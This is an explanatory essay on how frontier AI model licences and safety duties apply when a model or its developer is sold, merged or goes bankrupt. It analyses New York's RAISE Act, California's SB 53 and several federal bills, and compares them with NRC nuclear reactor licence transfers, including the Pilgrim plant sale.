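# What happens to a frontier AI model's licence when the model or its developer is sold, merged or goes bankrupt

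## What would a frontier model licence cover, and what can change hands?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. Several US laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations, the arithmetic steps used to produce the model. A licence for such a model would be a regulator's permission to train, hold, run or release it, normally subject to duties called licence conditions. Legislators and researchers have proposed such licences since at least 2023. They have written much about what a developer should have to prove to get a licence, but little about what happens to the licence when the developer is bought, merges, goes bankrupt or sells the model.

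No international licence for frontier models exists in December 2026, and the US Congress has not created a national one. The law on the point is therefore thin, and much of any answer has to come by comparison with older licences, such as those for nuclear reactors and radio frequencies, which cannot change hands without the regulator's consent. (Companies also give each other permission to use programs, by private contract. That is a software licence, a different thing, and no regulator takes part in it.)

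### Weights, training and deployment

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and for practical purposes they are the model. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides building and running a model into three stages. First, a developer assembles a cluster of thousands of specialised chips or rents one from a cloud company. Second, it trains the model, which starts with random weights and can do nothing. The developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model, repeatedly adjusting the weights to make its predictions slightly more accurate, and ends up with a very large file of weights. The third stage is deployment, in which a computer turns a user's question into numbers, passes them through the weights and turns the result back into words.

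Anyone with the model file and enough chips can run the model without the training data or the people who built it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of a 2023 white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call this the proliferation problem. Frontier models are harder to train than to use, so many more people could misuse one than could make one.

A developer can deploy a model by keeping the file on its own servers and letting customers send questions to it through a website. It can also publish the file, as Meta did with its Llama models, so that anyone can download or alter it. A regulator can supervise the website for as long as it runs, but can usefully intervene with a published file only before the upload.

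Smith uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how each stage could be licensed. Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need another to train a model there and would apply again before offering the model to customers. Smith also considers a single licence that begins before training, and a deployment licence that involves reviewing how the developer trained the model. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that national regulators issue a training licence for training runs above 10^25 operations, a compute licence for data centres above 10^17 operations per second, and an application licence for companies that build on a licensed model. Anderljung and his co-authors raise the possibility of licensing deployment and perhaps development, but leave open whether licensing was warranted or feasible at the time.

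If a licence covers only release to customers, a company could buy a model's weights and store them, or run them for its own staff, without needing approval. Some recent US proposals would narrow that gap. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline on 30 November that would also require a risk assessment before a company trains a model or deploys it internally, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

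### Approval without a licence in the United States

The nearest thing to a frontier licence in operation is the US government's informal approval of releases, which took shape in summer 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told the security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". He also told them to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

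Within the month the government was shaping releases anyway. An export directive of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw two models. White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called it the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the company had shared the participants' names with the government and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described a "collaborative back and forth" with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (Fortune, 2026). On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration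 had cleared a broad launch (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

Sources disagree on whether this amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it does, since the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* gives two reasons for developers to take part. The test is classified, so a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by taking part, and the government helps choose the partners who get early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing, with coverage that would have gaps if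 major developers declined to join.

The Center's reading describes GPT-5.6's release better than the official label does, because OpenAI put off a general launch and waited for a go-ahead. But an ordinary licence has a named holder and written conditions, and nobody has published such a document for GPT-5.6. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not make the text public. If another company had bought OpenAI that month, it could not have learned from any public text which obligations it had to keep meeting, or whether it needed to ask anyone before the purchase. The accord that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September does not solve this problem, because it too is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes.

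### Holder, weights or site

The proposals now in circulation differ in what the permission attaches to, and a sale affects each kind differently.

Some proposals would license the company. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework not yet introduced as a bill, borrows from the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate, smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority, and every charter would come up for reapproval after ten years. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 proposal also focuses on the developer. According to the summary from Senator Blumenthal's office, the licence would depend on the developer's programmes for managing risk, testing models and reporting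 incidents. A buyer of the weights alone would not acquire those programmes and would have to qualify for a licence itself. The sale of a whole company is harder for a regulator to handle, because the charter would still name the same company after the people the regulator vetted had left.

Other proposals would require approval of the model itself. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model; Hashim and colleagues see it as putting current practice into law. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would send covered models to the National Security Agency before first release and again after a substantial modification. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* gives the timetable as 30 days with a possible 30 more, after which the developer may deploy even if the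 government has not finished. Although this kind of approval would be for the model, it might not pass to every buyer of the weights, because the agency would also examine the developer's deployment plans, and a buyer's plans may be quite different.

A licence can also attach to a site or an activity, like Smith's data-centre licence or ControlAI's compute licence. Such a licence stays where the machines are, so if the weights leave the site, the operator keeps its licence but the regulator can no longer track the model.

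### Developer A and its five conditions

An invented case makes these differences easier to follow. Developer A holds a model of one trillion parameters, a parameter being a single weight. Each takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so the file comes to 10^12 × 2 bytes, which is about 2 terabytes. A has a licence under an imagined international agreement, with five conditions:

- A keeps the weights on secured servers in member states, meaning countries that have joined the agreement.
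- A runs a misuse filter on every query.
- A reports incidents to the regulator within 72 hours.
- A tests the model again after any modification.
- When A stops operating the model, it puts the weights into approved custody or deletes them.

Existing proposals contain similar conditions. Smith proposes secure facilities, access controls and programmes against insider threats. A draft bill from Anthropic has a parallel to the 72-hour limit, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the duty there falls on outside evaluators who find an imminent risk. Re-testing resembles the second review in the American AI Security Act. The last condition is closest to ControlAI's proposal that a regulator could delete the systems of a developer that breaks its prohibitions, though that deletion would be a punishment, and A's duty would arise even if A had broken no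 rules.

All five require somebody to act; having the file is not enough. The misuse filter is the clearest example. OpenAI describes several layers of protection for GPT-5.6. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are in the weights. Separate classifiers check the output as the model produces it; when they flag something serious, generation may stop while a larger model reviews the conversation. Staff and software also look for patterns across a customer's account. A company that acquired only the weights would get only the trained refusals, and it could weaken those by training the model further.

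### How the model can pass to someone else

Suppose company B wants A's model. The simplest route on paper is a share sale, in which B buys A's shares from their owners. A still holds the licence and the weights stay on the same servers, but B can now replace A's directors, cut its security budget or tell it to retrain the model. This is a transfer of control, a change in who can direct the licence holder, and it can happen without changing any entry in the licence.

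A merger may or may not change who holds the licence, depending on how it is structured. If A, the licensed developer, merges into B, A ceases to exist and B takes on its property and debts. If a subsidiary of B merges into A, A survives with B as its owner. B controls the same model on the same servers in either case, but a rule that applies only when the named holder changes would cover the first merger and not the second.

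In an asset sale, B buys the model's weights from A but does not buy A itself. The contract lists what else passes to B, which may or may not include the filter, the test records and the lease on the secured servers. Unless the regulator acts, the licence could stay with A after the model has moved to B, leaving B without a licence to operate it.

B may not need to buy anything to run the model. Under an exclusive software licence, A still owns the weights but gives B a copy and the sole right to run it, perhaps for the model's whole useful life. B then does everything the five conditions are meant to govern, but a rule about sales might not cover the arrangement because ownership hasn't changed.

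In the remaining routes, the weights change hands because of A's debts. A may have pledged the weights as security for a loan, in which case the lender can try to take them if A stops paying. A bank or an investment fund would probably want to resell the weights rather than run the model, but it has to keep them somewhere until it does. If A becomes insolvent, meaning that it cannot pay its debts, a court-supervised sale may follow to raise money for the creditors. In the United States, the court can order a free-and-clear sale, which frees the buyer from claims on the asset. Whether a regulator's conditions count as such claims is a question of bankruptcy law, and the answer could determine whether those conditions bind the buyer of A's model.

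### Selling the model and keeping it

All of these deals exist for reactors and radio frequencies too, but a seller of weights can keep a copy without the buyer noticing. The seller of a reactor no longer has it, and the buyer of a frequency band would soon notice interference if the seller kept transmitting. If A sends its 2 terabytes of weights to B over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, the transfer takes about 27 minutes and A still has the original. B's copy works equally well whether or not A then deletes the original, and B cannot tell from the file whether A has done so.

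Others besides A might also have a retained copy, meaning a copy of the weights that someone other than the buyer still has after the sale. The cloud company that hosted the model may have backups. A lender may have required a copy in safekeeping when it made the loan. A will probably have saved versions from earlier in training, and perhaps a compressed version with each weight rounded to 8 bits, which takes half the space and may work nearly as well. A promise to delete "the model" could leave several of these copies in place.

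Legislators have so far treated stray copies mainly as a matter of theft. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, counts unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which she has since revised. A copy that A keeps with B's agreement is hardly unauthorised, nor is a backup that the cloud company made under its contract.

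Suppose the regulator approves the asset sale and replaces A's name on the licence with B's. B must now meet all five conditions. If A kept a copy of the model, it can hold that copy without meeting any of them, unless the regulator made deletion a term of its approval or the law forbids anyone to hold such weights without a licence.

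## What do AI laws and bills say about a change of owner?

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act transferred a frontier developer's duties to a buyer who acquired every right in the model. The legislature then replaced that text, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires only a new filing after a sale. The act makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't create a licence, but it forbids the largest developers to operate in the state without a current filing, so it works partly like a register of licence holders.

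### The 2025 rule for buyers

The 2025 bill put its duties on a "large developer", defined as a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing for such training. In an early print of the bill from the New York State Senate, if a person transfers "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and keeps none of them, the recipient counts as the large developer and takes on the act's duties. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the same rule in the version that the legislature passed on 12 June 2025.

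If company B had bought developer A's model outright, that rule would have made B subject to the bill's safety duties even if B had never trained a model. B would have needed a written safety protocol before deploying the model. It would have had to keep its test records for as long as it deployed the model plus five years, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. B could not have deployed the model at all if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill set at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

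The rule on sales seems to have covered anyone who transferred a model, not only universities, though this is open to argument. The sentence applies to any "person" who transfers a model, and the bill defines that word to include companies, partnerships and individuals. Drafters who wanted to reach only universities could have repeated the phrase "colleges and universities" from the line before. The case for the narrower reading is that the sentence directly follows an exemption for accredited universities doing academic research, and Baker McKenzie presents the two together under the heading "Carveout". On that reading, the sentence closes a loophole that would have let a university train a model free of any duties and sell it to a company that had no duties either, because it had trained nothing. Since the bill was repealed, a court is unlikely ever to decide which reading is right.

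Even on the broad reading, the rule applied only if A transferred all its rights in the model. If A had sold the model but kept the right to use it in its own research, B could have run the model for millions of customers without becoming a large developer. The rule would not have covered an exclusive software licence either, since A would have kept the underlying rights. It also required only a transfer of rights, so A could have met it while keeping a copy of the weights. It is unclear whether even a complete sale would have released A, since A would still have trained the model and spent the money.

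### The text that takes effect in January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with amendments. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the amendments bring it closer to California's frontier model law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the 2025 article.

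Section 1420, the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), now defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner. The new definitions omit the earlier sentence that made a recipient the developer.

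Section 1428, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a large frontier developer to keep a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The developer must renew the statement "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", as well as every two years and after any material change to its contents. The statement must give the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts.

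That list leaves out the developer's models and anyone who buys them. If A owned three models and sold one to B, A's names, addresses, owners and contacts might all stay the same, and A could renew by refiling its old statement unchanged. The office may demand more information than the section lists, and it would have to use that power to learn who bought the model and where the weights went.

The section also doesn't name the party that must renew. A is the natural candidate because it has a statement to renew. But A needs a current statement only while it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, so if it sells its only model and closes, it has no further reason to file. B needs a statement only if it is a large frontier developer, which depends on what it did before the purchase. A sale could therefore leave nobody with a duty to tell the state about it. The act lets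 regulators make rules, as Gluck notes. A rule could probably settle who renews, but it could hardly impose the duty on a company outside the statutory definition.

Renewal gives the office notice, but section 1428 doesn't require the office to approve the new owner. The buyer of a nuclear reactor, by contrast, needs the regulator's consent before the transfer. If a developer fails to file, the office can hold a hearing and impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day of delay, plus any unpaid fees. A full year of delay would cost $365,000, less than a thousandth of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a required document and up to $3 million for later ones, but none of these penalties stops or reverses a sale.

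### A buyer that has never trained a model

Suppose B, a bank with $5 billion in revenue, buys A's weights and runs them unchanged. B has never trained a frontier model or initiated the training of one, so section 1420 does not make it a frontier developer, regardless of its revenue. B therefore has no duty to publish a safety framework, report incidents or file a disclosure statement.

A is still a frontier developer after the sale because it trained the model, but its remaining duties may do little good. A must report critical safety incidents that concern "its frontier models" within 72 hours of learning of them. It could argue that the model it sold is no longer its own, and it may never hear of an incident at B. The act also sets up a channel for the public to report incidents, which might be the only way the state finds out.

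New York's one argument against B is that the penalty clause in section 1428 applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure, and B operates the model. A court would probably be reluctant to fine B on that basis, because the clause punishes the lack of a disclosure filed "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The act also doesn't define "large frontier model".

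The repeal also reopened the gap suggested by Baker McKenzie's grouping of the old text. The new article exempts accredited universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research. A university could train a frontier model under that exemption and sell it to the bank. If the university kept no rights, the 2025 sentence would have made the bank a large developer on either reading, but under the 2027 text the bank has no duties.

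A might not need an outside buyer, because it could move the weights to a sister company that has trained nothing and let that company serve the customers. An affiliate's revenue counts towards the $500 million line, but its training history doesn't count towards the definition of a frontier developer. Under the early print of the 2025 bill, courts were to disregard corporate formalities where affiliated companies had set up their structure to avoid liability, but the penalty section of the new article has no such provision. New York could still argue that A and its sister company are together a person who trained the model, because the definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". That argument looks fairly strong for a transfer within one group but weak for a real sale between unrelated companies.

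### A buyer that trains the model further

B may want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Whether that makes B a frontier developer depends on whose computing counts. Suppose A used 3 × 10^26 operations to train the model and B adds 3 × 10^24, one per cent as much. Section 1420 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The total here is 3.03 × 10^26, so the fine-tuned model is plainly a frontier model.

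It is harder to tell whether B is the person who trained it. The definition of a frontier developer adds that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. If only B's own computing counts, B has used 3 per cent of the required amount and is not a frontier developer. If the original training run also counts, any fine-tuning by B might be enough to make it one. The words "the person has used" favour the first reading. The rule on cumulative computing favours the second, because it covers changes to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the same company built the original.

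Both answers produce odd results. If only B's own computing counts, B could train away the model's refusals to help with weapons and remain unregulated. If the original training run also counts, B becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning the model to refuse dangerous requests more often, while a competitor that bought the same weights and didn't modify them does not. A buyer that wanted to stay outside the act would then have a reason not to improve the model's safety.

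If the buyer counts as a frontier developer, its duties also depend on its size. Every frontier developer must report incidents and publish a basic report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Only large frontier developers need a safety framework and a disclosure statement. A company with no affiliates that investors set up last month to buy A's model had no revenue in the preceding calendar year, so it would not need either until it had earned more than $500 million in a year.

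### A purchase of the whole company

After a share sale, A is still the company that trained the model, so its status and duties continue. The act handles this better than a sale of the weights, and the deal may even add duties. If A had only $200 million in revenue, it was not a large frontier developer before the deal. Once B controls A, the two are affiliates, and B's $5 billion in revenue counts towards the total. B therefore comes under the full act if it buys the company, but none of the act applies to it if it buys only the weights.

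Ownership of the model has not changed, so the ownership trigger in section 1428 does not apply. A must probably renew its statement anyway, because the list of its owners has changed. The section requires a privately held developer to list everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or has held one in the past five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50 per cent. An investor could therefore buy 40 per cent of a publicly traded developer without appearing in the filing, even though that stake may be enough to choose the directors if the other shares are widely spread.

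The office would not learn B's plans for A from the statement either. B can instruct A to weaken its safety framework. The RAISE Act requires A to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. A must then comply with the published version, and the office has no power under these sections to insist on the old one.

### A sale to a government

The act defines a "person" through a list of businesses and associations that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Government ministries are not on the list, and the word "other" suggests that everything on it is nongovernmental. A government, US or foreign, would not become a frontier developer by buying A's weights, and it seems that it wouldn't by training its own model either. A state-owned company is a harder case, because the list includes companies but the closing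 words suggest that they must be private.

The definitions also exclude lawful activity of the federal government from "catastrophic risk", but they have no matching exclusion for foreign governments. The lack of one does little to help New York if the buyer is a foreign ministry, because the duties to assess and report such risks fall on developers, and the ministry isn't one. A would still have transferred ownership of a frontier model and would have to renew its own statement if it kept operating in the state.

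### When selling the weights counts as deployment

Section 1420 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A sale of the weights fits this definition well, because B gets the file to use, modify and copy as it likes. An exclusive software licence also fits, even though A remains the owner and the licence therefore does not trigger a renewal of the disclosure statement. A share sale gives B control of A but leaves the weights with A, so it is probably not a deployment.

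If the sale is a deployment, A may have to publish a transparency report by the time of the sale. The duty covers new frontier models and substantially modified versions of existing ones, so selling a model that A has offered to the public for a year would not require a new report, but selling an unreleased model would. The report would have to state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and a large frontier developer would also have to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The new text would make it difficult to sell a powerful unreleased model in complete secrecy.

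An exception covers making a model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. This makes sense for an outside laboratory that tests the model before release, but a buyer could also use the exception by stating in the contract that it was acquiring the weights for further development. The exception doesn't require the third party to return or delete the weights when the work is done, so a sale presented as a development project might need no report even if the buyer later put the model into service.

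The early print of the 2025 bill counted simply using a frontier model as deployment, so a company that bought the weights for its own staff would have deployed it. The 2027 definition requires a third party, so B's internal use would not count. The new article requires large frontier developers to manage the risks of internal use and to send the office summaries of their assessments, every three months unless they agree another schedule. But a buyer that has never trained a model is not a developer, whatever its size, so it may use the weights internally without sending the office anything.

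### California's law and the July bill in Congress

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, uses the same basic definition of a frontier developer as New York's law and the same $500 million threshold. According to Gluck's comparison, the two laws also define deployment the same way. California's developer duties would therefore not apply to a bank that bought the weights and ran them unchanged, for the same reason as in New York. Gluck's comparison lists no Californian equivalent of New York's disclosure statement, so the sale of a model would not trigger even the renewal that New York requires.

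The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a similar scheme into federal law. The version that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July also defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model. It omits New York's wording about the computing that "the person has used", so it is somewhat easier to argue that the bill covers a buyer who fine-tunes the model.

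The bill's heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months, including their affiliates' spending. The bill counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. The price of a finished model does not clearly fall into any of these categories, so B could pay $20 billion for A's weights, spend $50 million on fine-tuning, and stay far below the $1 billion threshold. A share sale might also have less effect than in New York, because the bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, but it would matter to a company that B had just bought.

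The July bill would cover sales more fully than New York does on one point. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new risk assessment, and gives "releasing a model weight" as an example. If A had offered the model only through its website, handing the weights to B could count as such a change, and A would then have to produce a new transparency report even though the model was not new. However, "releasing" might mean publishing the weights for everyone, not delivering them to one buyer.

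The definition of a developer limits who can be subject to the bill's emergency powers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict "a frontier developer's" development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal on a fresh finding. If B has never trained a model, it is not a frontier developer, and on this wording the Secretary could not order it to stop. An order against A would not affect B's copy. No other federal agency could restrict the model on the same grounds, because the summary describes this section as the only federal power to do so. Selling a dangerous model to a company with no training history would therefore put it beyond the reach of emergency orders, a result the bill's drafters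 are very unlikely to have intended.

The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier developers. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. New York's renewal requirement after a sale is arguably a transparency duty, so the clause might have blocked it too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November. He has not formally signed on to Trahan's revised version.

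### The bills of December 2026

The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues add that none of the three would override stronger state laws, so New York's filing rule could remain in force alongside them.

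The bills would apply at different moments, which affects the sales they could cover. MONITOR ties approval to release, so B could argue that it needs no approval to take over a service that A has already released with approval. If A sells an unreleased model privately, whether MONITOR applies depends largely on whether delivery to a single buyer counts as a release. SAFE also requires tests before internal deployment, so it may better cover a buyer that wants the weights only for its own staff, provided that the testing duty applies to whoever deploys the model and not only to the company that trained it.

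SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. After an asset sale, A has built the model but B runs it, so an injured person would need to know which of them to sue. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require a company to limit the growth of its models' capabilities or the resources it puts into developing them. Acquisitions could complicate these limits, because a company can get a stronger model by buying one instead of training it. A limit on training compute would not prevent that, but a limit on capabilities might if it counted purchased models. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

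The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require companies developing advanced systems to maintain ways of shutting them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If the seller's shutdown method works by cutting off its own servers, the buyer would need a separate method for the copy on its servers. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on companies developing or deploying "superintelligence AI", which they define partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Under such a ban, a buyer would have no licence to inherit. But if a company had already built such a system before the ban took effect, somebody would still own the weights, and storing them is neither developing nor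 deploying them in the ordinary sense of those words.

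## How does a nuclear reactor licence change hands?

Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, headed "Inalienability of Licenses", bars anyone from taking over a US reactor licence until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, has agreed in writing. This is much stricter than New York's rule for frontier models, which from 2027 will require a large developer that sells one to send the state a new filing. The NRC has applied section 184 to more than a hundred deals, enough to show how a consent rule works in practice and where it is weak.

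### What needs the NRC's consent

Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids any transfer of a licence, "either voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly", unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has full information, finds that the transfer complies with the act and consents in writing. The NRC's regulation, 10 CFR 50.80 (eCFR, *Transfer of licenses*), repeats the ban and extends it to "any right thereunder". A company therefore needs consent even if it keeps its reactor and transfers only the authority to run it.

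The word "involuntarily" covers cases where a holder loses the plant against its will. Under 50.80, the NRC may ask an applicant for a court judgment showing its right to possess the site. That right remains subject to the licensing rules, so a court can decide who gets the plant without deciding who may operate it.

The word "indirectly" brings parent companies under Section 184, which applies to a "transfer of control" as well as to a change of holder. Anyone who buys the parent of the company named on a licence therefore needs consent. Setting up a new holding company above an existing licence holder also counts, according to the NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers*. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers* explains that most applications are for indirect transfers and follow from mergers far up the plant's chain of ownership.

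### From application to closing

The process begins with an application. It must explain the deal and its purpose, and give as much information about the new holder's identity, skills and finances as a first-time applicant would have to give.

The NRC then publishes a notice, and anyone whose interests the transfer may affect can ask for a hearing. Section 189 of the act gives them that right, but they must raise at least one specific dispute with the application and support it with facts or expert opinion. The NRC (1998) issued a rule that made these hearings less formal. It explained that applications for reactor transfers had risen from two or three a year to more than 20 in fiscal 1997, as the electricity industry restructured, and that such deals were usually urgent.

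The NRC's staff check whether the new holder has the expertise to run the plant safely. This is seldom an issue in an indirect transfer, because the licence holder stays the same. They also compare the new holder's expected revenue with five years of projected operating costs, though a regulated electric utility generally doesn't have to pass this test. Finally, they check its insurance and whether a foreign company would control it.

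The new holder must separately give "reasonable assurance" that money will be available for decommissioning, which means dismantling the closed reactor and cleaning up the site. One accepted method is to put the money in advance into a trust that the holder does not control. The holder may assume the fund will grow by up to 2 per cent a year above inflation until the work is done.

In 1998 David Leonardi, a reactor operator, thought the tests left out the plant's staff. The NRC had assumed that transfers do not usually involve important changes of personnel. Leonardi called this "a dangerous assumption" and wanted every applicant to submit a plan for keeping critical employees. The NRC declined to add that requirement to a rule about hearings, but it agreed that an expected loss of critical staff could justify refusing a transfer or attaching a condition to it.

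Under 50.80, the NRC "will approve" the application if it finds that the new holder is qualified and that the transfer otherwise complies with the law. That wording does not require the NRC to consider whether the new holder would be better than the old one, or whether the sale is a good idea.

The NRC approves a transfer by issuing an order, usually with conditions. The companies can then close the sale, and the NRC amends the licence to show the new names and remove terms that no longer apply.

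The NRC reviewed more than 115 applications, or between five and six a year, from its 1999 approval of the sale of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor to January 2020. Its count does not separate approvals from refusals. Even a count of refusals would understate the effect of the reviews, since a company that expects a refusal can change its application or withdraw it. In 1998 the NRC expected to finish routine cases within about six to eight months of giving notice.

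### The sale of the Pilgrim plant

The energy company Entergy held the licence for the Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station in Plymouth, Massachusetts, through two subsidiaries, one that owned the plant and one that operated it. In July 2018 Entergy agreed to sell all the shares in the subsidiary that owned the plant to Holtec International, a company that was building a business in dismantling closed reactors. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Settlement Agreement* records that the price was nominal. Holtec would take over the clean-up and a decommissioning trust of at least $1.03 billion.

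The deal combined both kinds of transfer. The company that owned Pilgrim remained the same legal entity under a new name, Holtec Pilgrim, so its part of the licence moved indirectly. The authority to operate the site passed directly from Entergy's other subsidiary to a new Holtec company. The companies applied for both transfers on 16 November 2018, and the NRC gave notice on 31 January 2019. The reactor shut down permanently in May 2019.

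Holtec relied entirely on the trust to fund the project. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* of November 2020, Holtec estimated the total cost at $1.134 billion: $593 million for decommissioning, $501 million for managing the used fuel and $40 million for restoring the site. That was about $100 million more than the trust held, and Holtec expected investment growth to cover the difference. Its projection ended in 2063 with $3.6 million left in the trust. The plan also needed an exemption from the NRC's rules, which reserve trust money for decommissioning, because nearly half of the planned spending was for other purposes.

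On 20 February 2019, Massachusetts and a local group, Pilgrim Watch, asked for hearings. The state made its fullest case in a letter of 21 August, *Objection of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts to Proposed Staff Action* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2019). NRC staff had asked Holtec to redo its projection using the agency's standard formula for decommissioning costs. The formula added about $41 million to the costs, but the new projection left $11.6 million in the trust, more than the first had. The state suspected that Holtec had left out the tax on the trust's earnings. With the tax included, the state calculated a shortfall of more than $50 million.

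The state also questioned whether Holtec was suitable to hold the licence. It wrote that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had temporarily barred Holtec from its contracts in 2010 after a bribery investigation, and that the NRC had cited Holtec for two violations in April 2019. Holtec also planned to dismantle six reactors at four sites, which the state called unprecedented.

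Another objection concerned a condition already in the licence. When an earlier owner, Boston Edison, sold Pilgrim, the NRC required the new owner to have access to a contingency fund of at least $50 million. Holtec asked the NRC to delete that condition, and the staff did so in the licence amendment that accompanied the transfer, reasoning that the amendment only made the licence match the transfer. Pilgrim Watch replied that the condition bound the company that owned the plant, and that only this company's name and shareholders had changed. Pilgrim Watch seems to have the better argument. Holtec answered that it relied on the trust alone and had offered no other backing. That explains why Holtec wanted the condition deleted, but it doesn't show that the deletion was a formality.

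### Why approval came before the hearing requests were settled

The staff approved the transfer on 22 August 2019, one day after the state's letter. Governor Charlie Baker, the attorney general and local state representatives had all appealed for a delay (MV Times, 2019). The sale closed four days after the approval.

The commissioners had not yet ruled on either request for a hearing. Under NRC rules, the staff should decide promptly even while such a request is pending, because the agency treats the staff's review and the hearing process as separate. The staff's approval lets the sale go ahead, but it stays provisional until the commissioners have dealt with the objections, so the companies close at their own risk. Under the NRC's order, *In the Matter of Entergy Nuclear Generation Company* (2019), the companies would have to restore the plant's previous ownership if the commissioners overturned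 the approval.

In August the commissioners rejected the state's request for a 90-day pause, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019). After the closing, the state and Pilgrim Watch asked them to suspend the approval. All four serving commissioners refused in December, Schneidmiller (2019) reported in *NRC Rejects Requests for Immediate Stay of Pilgrim Plant License Transfer*. According to Exchange Monitor, they refused because the objectors had not shown that they faced imminent harm.

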